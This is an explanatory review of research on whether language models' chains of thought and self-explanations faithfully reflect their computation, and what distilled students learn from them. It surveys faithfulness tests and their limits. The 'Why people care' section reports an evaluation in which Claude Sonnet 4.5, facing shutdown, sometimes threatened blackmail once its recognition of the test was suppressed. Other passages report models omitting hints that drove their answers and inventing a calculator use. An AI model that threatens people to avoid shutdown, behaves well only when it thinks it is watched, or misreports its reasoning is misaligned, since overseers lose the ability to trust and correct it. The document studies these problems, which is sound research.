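# Whether distillation and model explanations faithfully transmit a model's reasoning

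## What does it mean to pass on a model's reasoning faithfully?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its computation is the vast amount of hidden arithmetic it does on internal numbers between receiving a question and giving an answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is working that comes before the final answer, and most will explain an answer on request. People read these texts to find out how the model reached its answer. Developers also use them to train other models, which they call distillation. In both cases, some of the original reasoning may be passed on, and some may be lost or replaced.

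### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, published by Anthropic in March 2025) describes a small case in which a model's text does not match its computation. The researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable substitute, whose units often stand for something a person can name, and mapped which units influence which others.

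Two paths run in parallel. One estimates the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and works like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The output is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The map for this longer exchange showed the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. In their account, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums through a separate process of adjustment that didn't have to produce the schoolbook method.

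The model's explanation is partly accurate. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a 5, but the explanation omits the estimate, and the carry seems to be made up.

A single sum is limited evidence of how language models add. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is common. Other models add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helices, which is also not column addition. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that a simple classifier could read carries from the internal activity of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

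Reading a carry off a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could also read carries inside Olmo-3, whose developers release its intermediate training stages. He then tried to switch the carry from 0 to 1, or back, to see whether the answer would change to match. On 64 pairs of problems, his more successful method gave the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model and 1.6% in an earlier stage. That may mean the model adds some other way, or that he intervened in the wrong place. Dalton calls the 2025 evidence on conventional algorithms in language models suggestive, and that seems true of the whole literature on this point.

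### What a student would learn from the explanation

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which proposed moving what a large network had learned into a small one that could serve many users. The student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. For example, the teacher might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. Such differences carry information about how the teacher generalises. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when it trained without the teacher and 74 when it also trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

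Hinton and colleagues viewed a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and liked this view because it does not tie the knowledge to any particular network. In this sense, a student that gives the same answers as its teacher has the teacher's knowledge, even if it reaches them differently. Researchers call how closely the two agree fidelity, and distinguish it from accuracy because a student can copy its teacher's mistakes.

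With language models, the outputs are text. The student usually starts as a base model, which already has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and often its own way of doing arithmetic. The developer can train it on the teacher's answers alone. In reasoning distillation, the developer also trains it on the teacher's chains of thought, here called reasoning traces.

Suppose a developer collects thousands of sums from Claude 3.5 Haiku, puts the explanation about carrying before each answer, and trains a student model on the result. Lindsey and colleagues did not run this experiment. The student might learn to write out the ones, the carry and the tens, and then take its answer from what it had written. It would then get the right answers by a procedure the teacher did not use, and the explanation that misdescribed the teacher would describe the student fairly well. Or the student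 might learn to produce the sentences about carrying while its weights computed 95 by some third method. In that case its explanation would misdescribe its own computation, as the teacher's did.

We might be able to tell these students apart by their mistakes, but not by their correct answers. A model that adds in columns can drop a carry and answer 85. It could not make that mistake on 31 + 42, which has no carry, but a model that relies on a rough estimate could still be off by ten.

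The first outcome is at least possible, because written steps can help a model reach its answer. Dalton took the chains of thought that Olmo-3 wrote at three stages of its training and had each stage answer from the others' text. Accuracy depended mostly on which stage wrote the text and hardly at all on which stage read it, and text from the final stage helped all three. The experiment shows that written reasoning can help another model, but it changed no weights, so it leaves open what a student would learn from training on that reasoning.

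### From the computation to a reader or a student

A model's computation produces a chain of thought, which a person or, often, a second model may summarize. A person then reads the chain of thought or summary, or training on it changes a student model's weights. A model can also skip the chain of thought and give a self-explanation, which is its own account in ordinary language of why it answered as it did.

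The largest loss probably comes at the start, because most of the computation never takes a form the model could put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word the model is disposed to use later. These patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the internal activity. When researchers asked Claude to name what it was thinking of, its answer matched these patterns, and it changed accordingly when they swapped one pattern for another. Claude could report much less of its other internal activity.

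The tenth that the model can report does seem to be important. When researchers removed the patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly nothing. In another test, researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence, and "nine" appeared among the patterns, followed by "seven". A model might therefore be able to report the result of each step in its reasoning but not how it got from one to the next. That would fit the addition case, though nobody has shown that the two findings have the same cause. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, notes that the tool captures the structure only approximately and, in its basic form, finds only concepts that fit in a single token.

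Text can also contain steps that never took place. In a plain-language post on its 2025 work, Anthropic asked whether a model's written steps are the ones it took or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion". An explanation written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model reads its own earlier words as it continues, so the chain may be part of the computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that some problems require written intermediate steps, since a model does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token and can get further by continuing from a partial result it has written down. But a chain of thought may also contribute nothing to the answer, even though it comes first.

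Summarising a model's reasoning also requires choosing what matters. The summariser can leave out a false start that explains the final answer, or add a causal link that the original lacked. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model putting a technical explanation into everyday words may over-interpret, omit, or invent causal claims, even when the original explanation was faithful.

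How much of the reasoning is lost at the receiving end depends on who or what receives the text. A doctor may spot the flaw in a diagnosis that a patient finds convincing because of its technical vocabulary. A student model has relevant background knowledge only if its earlier training supplied it. Training on the text pushes the student's weights towards whatever makes that text more likely, and many different computations can produce the same sentence.

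### Faithful, plausible, correct and useful

The standard vocabulary for discussing faithfulness predates today's models. When Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a typical explanation was a heat-map that coloured the input words by their supposed importance. They complained that researchers kept confusing plausibility, which means that an explanation convinces people, with faithfulness, which means that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's answer.

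Factual correctness and usefulness are also distinct from these properties. An explanation is factually correct if its claims are true and its steps are sound. For a chain of thought, this is close to what Nwadike and colleagues call validity. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do something better, such as decide whether to accept the answer. The account of carrying the 1 is plausible and correct, and would be useful to a child learning to add, but it isn't faithful.

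Each property can also occur alone:

- **Faithful.** Imagine that the model's internal table wrongly gave 4 for 6 + 9, that it therefore answered 94, and that it explained itself with an accurate list of several thousand active units. The list would represent the computation, but the arithmetic would be false and a lay reader could neither believe it nor use it.
- **Plausible.** When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had none, and their map showed no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess.
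- **Factually correct.** Someone asks why 36 + 59 is 95, and the model replies that 95 is odd and divisible by 19. Both statements are true and neither is a reason.
- **Useful.** Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighted commas convince nobody and have nothing to do with the computation, but they warn the user off a bad answer.

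That last case partly conflicts with the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Whether an explanation must be faithful to be useful depends on whether the person acts on the model's answer or on the content of the explanation. The punctuation marks help a user who only has to accept or reject answers, but an engineer who took them at face value and tried to fix the model's handling of commas would be wasting her time.

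Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing a model's explanations with ones that people wrote also measures plausibility, because a model scores higher when it reasons as a person would.

They also argued for measuring how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it must lose information, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two don't match. For example, the explanation that a model adds by carrying might be poor for two-digit sums that the model answers in one word and quite good for six-digit sums that it writes out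 column by column.

The proposal's weakness is that "sufficiently faithful" means little without a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left to others to develop. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Other tests make different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Even so, treating faithfulness as a matter of degree seems right, because every explanation fails the strict standard, which therefore can't help us choose between explanations.

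### Why people care

Much of the concern comes from oversight, because people who supervise a model can usually read only what it writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its internal patterns before it had written anything. When researchers suppressed the patterns that marked the scene as staged, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who read only the original output might have attributed the good behaviour entirely to good values.

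A more everyday version of the problem arises when people rely on a model's advice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, she may be worse off than with no explanation, because it could hide a factor she would have rejected. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

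When a model's explanations are used to train another model, correct steps can matter more than faithful ones. A developer who needs a student that adds correctly may do better with a textbook explanation of carrying than with a true account of the estimates and lookup tables the teacher used. But the developer may also want to rely on what testers learned about the teacher. If the student reaches the same answers by a different procedure, tests of how the teacher fails are weak evidence about how the student will fail.

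## How is faithfulness tested?

Researchers test faithfulness by working out what should follow if a model's explanation were faithful and checking whether it does, because nobody can compare the explanation directly with the model's whole computation. If a hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. If the written steps led to the answer, changing a step should sometimes change the answer. Each test checks only one consequence of faithfulness, so the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

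### Planting a cue

In a cue test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Among the cases where the model changed its answer to B, they count how many chains of thought mention the expert. Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. Their cues included a suggested answer and a set of worked examples in which the answer was always A (described in Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*).

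Some answers would have changed without the cue, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Researchers can estimate how many by counting switches to options that the cue did not favour. For example, suppose they ask 100 four-option questions, each with a cue pointing to an option the model did not choose the first time. The model switches to the cued option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10. Each of those two options therefore seems to receive about 5 random switches, and presumably about 5 of the 30 switches to the cued option were random too. If the chain of thought mentions the cue in 15 of those 30 cases, the raw rate is 50%, and the corrected rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%. In general, if a share p of answers moves to the cued option and a share q moves to other new options, and each question has n options, the cue explains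 a fraction 1 − q / ((n − 2)p) of the switches to the cued option. Dividing the raw rate by this fraction gives the corrected rate. The calculation assumes that random switches spread evenly over the options, which they may not if one wrong answer is especially tempting.

If a cue changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain omits a cause of the answer. This result doesn't show how the model used the cue or whether the rest of the chain is accurate. A chain that mentions the cue may still misdescribe its influence. For instance, the model may write that it ignored an expert's opinion when that opinion changed its answer.

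*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same chains of thought. Simple pattern-matching gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, a longer pipeline gave 82.6%, and a Sonnet model acting as a judge gave 69.7%. The classifiers used different standards, ranging from whether the text mentions the cue at all to whether it presents the answer as depending on the cue. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless we know which standard the researchers used.

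Parcalabescu and Frank also object that the model may not recognise the cue as an influence, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to report it. This objection matters a great deal to whether a model is hiding something, but less to whether its explanation is complete, because an explanation that omits a cause is incomplete even if the model didn't recognise that cause.

A similar test works for self-explanations. A helper model inserts a few words into the question, and if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention those words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. But the new words may have changed how the tested model read another part of the question, in which case the explanation could be right to mention that part instead.

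Cue tests also become less informative as models improve, because they can only use cases in which the cue changed the answer. Suppose 1,000 questions yield 300 such cases with an older model and 20 with a newer one that mostly ignores the cue. With only 20 cases, each chain of thought changes the measured faithfulness rate by five percentage points, and many of the 20 answers could have changed by chance. The remaining cases also probably come from questions on which the model was unsure, so they are a poor guide to the rest of its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem. It cites the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admitted to having no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

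A model that resists cues is more robust, but we still don't know whether it would mention the things that do influence it. Smaller models can still be tested this way because cues strongly influence them. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge 100 everyday disputes. It took the side the cue favoured in 95% of them with the cue and 37% without it.

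### Editing the written reasoning

Researchers can change the chain of thought instead of the question and see whether the answer changes. The standard versions of this test come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each question in eight multiple-choice sets, they collected 100 chains of thought from a model with 175 billion weights and split each chain into sentences.

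In the simplest version, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short after each sentence, starting from an empty chain, and asked for the answer at once. They recorded how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full chain. If the answer is already the same after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not produce it. They summarised the results as the area over the curve of these match rates, which is roughly the chance, averaged over all cutting points, that the shortened chain leads to a different answer. Algebra word problems scored 0.44 and easy science questions scored 0.02.

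Another test was to insert errors into the model's written reasoning. In one question, 30% of a made-up people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. A second model then changed the 24% in the written reasoning to 20%, and the first model continued from there. It worked out 6%, found that this wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The model clearly relied on the altered reasoning, even though the right figure was still in the question.

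Two more edits test whether a chain of thought helps for reasons other than its visible content. In one, a second model paraphrases the chain without seeing the question, to remove any information hidden in the exact wording. In the other, the researchers replace the chain with rows of dots, to test whether the model benefits only from having more tokens to process. If accuracy stays the same after paraphrasing, the exact wording was probably unimportant, and if it stays the same with the dots, the content probably was too. On the 2023 model, paraphrasing made little difference and the dots brought no gain in accuracy.

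Lanham and colleagues designed each edit to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but considered none of them conclusive. If the answer changes, the text affects the answer, but the sentences may not play the role a reader would assign to them. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It may have been determined before the model wrote any reasoning, or the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. Even if the answer was determined early, the chain could still accurately describe how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning that comes after the conclusion is more likely to be unfaithful, but need not be.

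The tests are weakest on questions that the model can answer without written reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that researchers then cannot tell from an unchanged answer whether the model was following the chain or only the question. In Lanham and colleagues' data, accuracy on the easy science questions was 96% with or without a chain of thought, so the small effect of cutting the chain was to be expected. The quality of the inserted errors is another problem. The model that wrote them produced a plausible error at least 80% of the time, so a fair number of the edits may not have been errors.

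### Continuing many times from the same point

An edited reasoning chain is text the model did not write and perhaps never would. Du and colleagues avoid this by leaving the chain unedited and running the model forward from different points in it to find out how much a particular step raised the chance of the final answer.

Call the step a, and call everything before it, including the question, s. The researchers first run the model from s to the end many times, letting it write a new next step each time. The share of runs that reach the final answer estimates V(s), the value of that point. They then add the original step and run the model many times from there, which gives an estimate of Q(s, a). The difference is the step's advantage:

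A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The "final answer" can mean the correct answer or the one that the original trace reached. To test faithfulness, Du and colleagues use the second, right or wrong, because they want to explain what the model did. V(s) measures what happens when the model chooses its own next step, which may well be similar to the original step, so it does not show what would happen if the model had to do without that step.

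In one geometry problem, the model wrote that its error might lie in the coordinates of point A. Before that sentence, about 52% of runs reached the final answer, and after it about 94% did, so the sentence's advantage was 0.42. Earlier in the trace, the model had also suspected an error in the set-up of the problem, but that sentence made no difference, and a reader would have had trouble telling which of the two mattered.

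The estimates are noisy and require a lot of computation. Du and colleagues used 50 runs from each step, so a trace of 600 steps needs about 30,000 continuations. If the true chance is one half, an estimate from 50 runs has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10 points, which is as large as the smallest effect they wanted to detect. They therefore fitted the whole sequence of estimates as flat stretches with jumps between them, and called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that its jump exceeded 10 points.

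A step can have zero advantage and still be essential to the argument. If a model is good enough to work out whether a long logical expression is true from any point in its reasoning, a line that evaluates one part of the expression has no advantage, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. The measure is most useful on problems that the model solves only some of the time. Even there, a high advantage shows that a step mattered, but not why. The sentence about point A may have helped because of what it said about the coordinates, as Du and colleagues interpret it, but its advantage would be the same if it had helped for some other reason.

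Du and colleagues reject an alternative measure, the total change a step causes in the probabilities of all possible answers. They object that this total also rises when probability moves from one irrelevant wrong answer to another, and that it does not show whether the step brought the model closer to its final answer.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Counterfactual simulation tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. If the explanation for a heart disease diagnosis is the patient's age, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's diagnosis for a younger patient.

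*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this into a procedure with two models. The reference model is given a patient's details and produces a diagnosis and an explanation. The researchers then pick a second patient who differs slightly from the first. A predictor model is given both patients' details and the first diagnosis. It guesses the reference model's diagnosis for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then run the reference model on the second patient and score both guesses against its actual diagnosis.

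Over many such pairs, the normalized simulatability gain is:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations add 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that they made the predictor less accurate.

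The subtraction matters because neighbouring cases often get the same answer. A predictor could do well just by repeating the first diagnosis, and an explanation should get no credit for that. The division makes easy and hard data sets more comparable, but it also magnifies noise. If the predictor is already right on 950 pairs out of 1,000, ten additional lucky guesses produce a gain of 0.20.

The test depends heavily on how researchers choose the second case. If they change one detail at a time, they don't test how the model combines details. If they insert random words or let a language model invent the changes, they can produce medically impossible patients. And if the second case is too different, the predictor needs facts that the explanation didn't cover. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the example of a model's explanation that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it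 weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question compares the pea with a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight. To avoid these problems, the researchers took second cases from real records that differed from the first in at most two features. They used seven data sets, including medical, employment and income records and a set of moral dilemmas.

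A plausible explanation might help the predictor just by supplying general knowledge about heart disease. To check for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same diagnosis. If the substitute helps as much, the original probably contained no information specific to the model that wrote it.

Simulation has a practical advantage over cue tests because it doesn't require the model to make a mistake. Even a very good model should give different answers to patients who differ in ways that matter. But the test measures how well an explanation describes the model's behaviour, and different computations can produce the same behaviour. For example, the test can't assess Claude's account of carrying the 1, because a predictor that can add will foresee every correct sum without any explanation. Its accuracy without one is therefore 100%, and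 the formula divides by zero.

Randomness in the reference model also limits the score. The researchers calculated that even a predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach a gain of only 77.8%, because the model sometimes gives a different answer. The score also depends on the predictor, since a stronger one might learn more from an explanation or need it less. Because the score is an average, it could be high even if a few explanations were badly misleading. The main experiments cover only questions with two possible answers.

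### Finding the answer inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for when it settles on an answer and compare that with when its reasoning trace states the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for nine open models.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to hidden states from the middle of the model, which roughly shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Researchers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a particular piece of information in the hidden states.

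Li and colleagues used the logit lens to read off the probability of the correct answer at the end of each written step. They treated the model as committed to the answer if this probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace yet. Their main score is the share of steps on which the two signals match. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the answer first appears at step 9, but the probability is above 0.3 from step 3 onwards. The signals match at steps 1 and 2, when neither shows the answer, and at steps 9 and 10, when both do. Agreement is therefore 40%, and the model committed to the answer six steps before it appeared in the trace.

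The lens might be picking up something other than a commitment, so Li and colleagues checked it in several ways. A tuned version of the lens agreed with it at least 99.2% of the time, but the two methods are so similar that this is only mildly reassuring. Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into another prompt and has the model put it into words, agreed with the lens on about three quarters of the steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found an answer that the lens missed. The lens therefore seems more likely to detect a commitment too late than too early.

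They also tested whether the signal affects the model's answer, by removing the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer and checking whether the model's answer switched between right and wrong. They tried four strengths of removal and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, which makes finding an effect more likely.

Because the method tracks the correct answer, a model that settles early on a wrong one will look uncommitted. The method also measures when the model reached an answer but reveals little about how. Someone who solves a crossword clue in a second and spends a minute checking it can still give an honest account of both, and a model that commits to an answer at step 3 might similarly be checking it in steps 4 to 9. Li and colleagues call such later steps "confabulated", but they use the word only for the timing pattern and allow that the steps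 may involve computation that the lens doesn't detect. As with the carries that Dalton read inside Olmo-3, finding information in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. Only people with access to the hidden states can run the test, so most outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models.

### Do these tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests available when they wrote measured self-consistency rather than faithfulness. These tests change the input and check whether the outputs fit together. A model trained to imitate both answers and explanations might produce the two by separate internal routes, so the explanation could agree perfectly with the answer without describing how the model got it. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also doubt that looking inside the model would settle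 the matter, because nobody has said how much the two routes may differ before an explanation stops being faithful.

Researchers compared the tests by running them on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. When LLaMA 2-7B, a 2023 model, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of its explanations passed, depending on the test.

GPT-2, a much older model, shows how this can happen. On the same task, its answers hardly responded to anything the researchers did to the text. It scored 100% on the cue test, because no cue changed its answer, and 0% on the tests that cut the chain short or inserted errors, because these didn't change its answer either. The same indifference counted as perfectly faithful in one test and completely unfaithful in another. (A cue test that discards cases in which the answer stays the same would have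 given no score at all.)

Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, a measure that compares the parts of the question that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation. It hides different combinations of words in the question and estimates how much each word contributes to the answer, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. It then estimates how much each word contributes to every token of the explanation and averages over the tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. It is close to 1 when the same words drive both the answer and the explanation, and can fall as low as −1.

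This shows something that comparing answers cannot, but Parcalabescu and Frank still call it a measure of self-consistency, and the addition example suggests they are right. The numbers 36 and 59 presumably influence both Claude's answer and its explanation that it carried the 1. An explanation can depend on the same parts of the question as the answer and still misdescribe how the model used them.

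Their objection is convincing as a warning about what passing a test means, but it has less force when an explanation fails one. If researchers plant a cue and the answer follows it more often than expected by chance, they know one cause of the answer without looking inside the model. An explanation that omits that cause is incomplete on any definition of faithfulness. Similarly, if inserting an error into the written text changes the answer, the text affects the answer. Neither these findings nor a high score on the tests shows that the rest of the text is accurate.

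*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, accepts that the tests are forms of self-consistency and sees this as an opportunity. In one test it describes, researchers change the factors that the chain of thought named as decisive, then check whether the model's new answer is the one the chain implied. The same comparison could serve as a training target. The choice of test would then matter more, because developers would need to know whether training on one measure also improves the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) studies that question, and treats every existing measure as a proxy because there is no gold standard to check it against.

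Newer comparisons also find large disagreements. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to the same explanations of answers to ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. Averaged over four models, 48% of the explanations passed one measure and failed the other, from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Two coin tosses would differ 50% of the time, although the disagreement expected by chance depends on how often explanations pass each measure. Both measures could be sound and test different things, but then neither should be called a measure of faithfulness without specifying which aspect it tests.

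### Checking the tests against known cases

We can choose between tests by trying them on explanations we already know are faithful or unfaithful. *FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought for this purpose, from four models answering questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general factual knowledge. Two specialists labelled each chain separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and dropped those they couldn't settle. They marked over 300 chains as unfaithful, either because the reasoning seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen or because the steps didn't really connect with the question or the answer. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness.

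Shen and colleagues then scored eleven detection methods against these labels. They used F1, which combines the share of unfaithful chains that a method catches with the share of its flagged chains that are unfaithful, on a scale from 0 to 100. Language models that read and judged the chain usually did best. On logic questions answered by Llama 3.1, for example, one such judge scored 77.7, compared with 47.9 for inserting errors and 35.4 for random guessing. But on biology questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing steps scored 66.7 and the judge only 42.5.

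This ranking is hard to interpret because the specialists had no access to the computation either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning is unobservable in their setting, and use visible signs in the text as a substitute. This favors a judge model that looks for the same signs over a method that tests whether the text affects the answer. The specialists would also accept a neat schoolbook addition with no missing steps or contradictions, even if the model had found the answer some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg made this objection more generally, arguing that human ratings measure plausibility. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because Du and colleagues found that models reading a trace are poor at identifying the steps that resampling shows to be consequential. The benchmark is useful for finding chains with visible faults, but not for determining which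 test comes closest to the computation.

Developers could evaluate faithfulness tests by training a model to base its decisions on a known factor. For example, they could train it to reject loan applications from one postcode, then confirm that it does so by changing only the postcode. They would then know one real cause of each rejection, and could see which tests detect the problem when the model cites the applicant's income instead. This extends the cue test from a hint in the prompt to a rule in the weights, and it would also work on a model too capable to be misled by hints.

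If a test missed the postcode rule, that would be a good reason to distrust the test elsewhere, but detecting the rule would be weaker evidence that the test works. A single crude rule added by special training may be much easier to detect than the many overlapping habits a model picks up from ordinary text, and the training might also change how the model explains itself. The developers would know only one cause of the model's decisions, so they could recognise an explanation that left out that cause but could not confirm that any explanation was complete.

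## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

A model can leave something that decided its answer out of its chain of thought, or keep writing as if undecided after it has settled the question. Researchers found both problems in models from 2023 and still find them in 2026, but how often they occur depends heavily on the model and the task. Chains of thought tend to reveal most when the model could not have answered without writing down its steps.

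### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts and found that models could argue for the answer a cue suggested without mentioning the cue. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this as rationalising answers that came from superficial features of the prompt. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues showed that models, especially larger ones, could give the same answer even when their written reasoning was cut short or contained errors.

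Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2025). They gave the models six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer left in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's open model R1 did so 39% of the time. Rewarding a model for correct answers made its chains of thought more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off.

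Reasoning models still seem to do better than models without this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. It used only one kind of hint, a user's opinion.

More recent figures look better still. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in about 88% of cases, but in its answer to the user in only about 33%. It acknowledged the hint in both places in about 32% of cases, only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

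The models and questions differ, and a model can acknowledge a hint without stating that the hint decided its answer, so we shouldn't conclude that chains of thought became two or three times as faithful within a year. Comparing the chain with the final answer is more reliable because it uses the same models and cases. Someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the hints that the chain reveals.

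### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

Few real questions contain planted hints, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y larger than X?". A model that answers No to both contradicts itself.

For example, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered No. When the researchers swapped the two places, it reasoned instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered No again. It answered No to the original question in 198 of 200 runs and to the swapped one in 126 of 200. Each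 argument looks reasonable alone, but the model dropped a good method, comparing hemispheres, when that method would have led to Yes.

Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten answers per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards Yes or No by at least five points.
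- It did worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean.

The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), with a small reasoning budget, and a slightly higher rate with the largest budget. For some questions, it refused to answer after shorter reasoning but made up grounds for a Yes or No when it reasoned for longer.

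These rates are lower than the 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the paper because the researchers removed many ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. An ambiguous pair doesn't automatically count as unfaithful, but the lowest rates are so small that a few ambiguous pairs could account for them.

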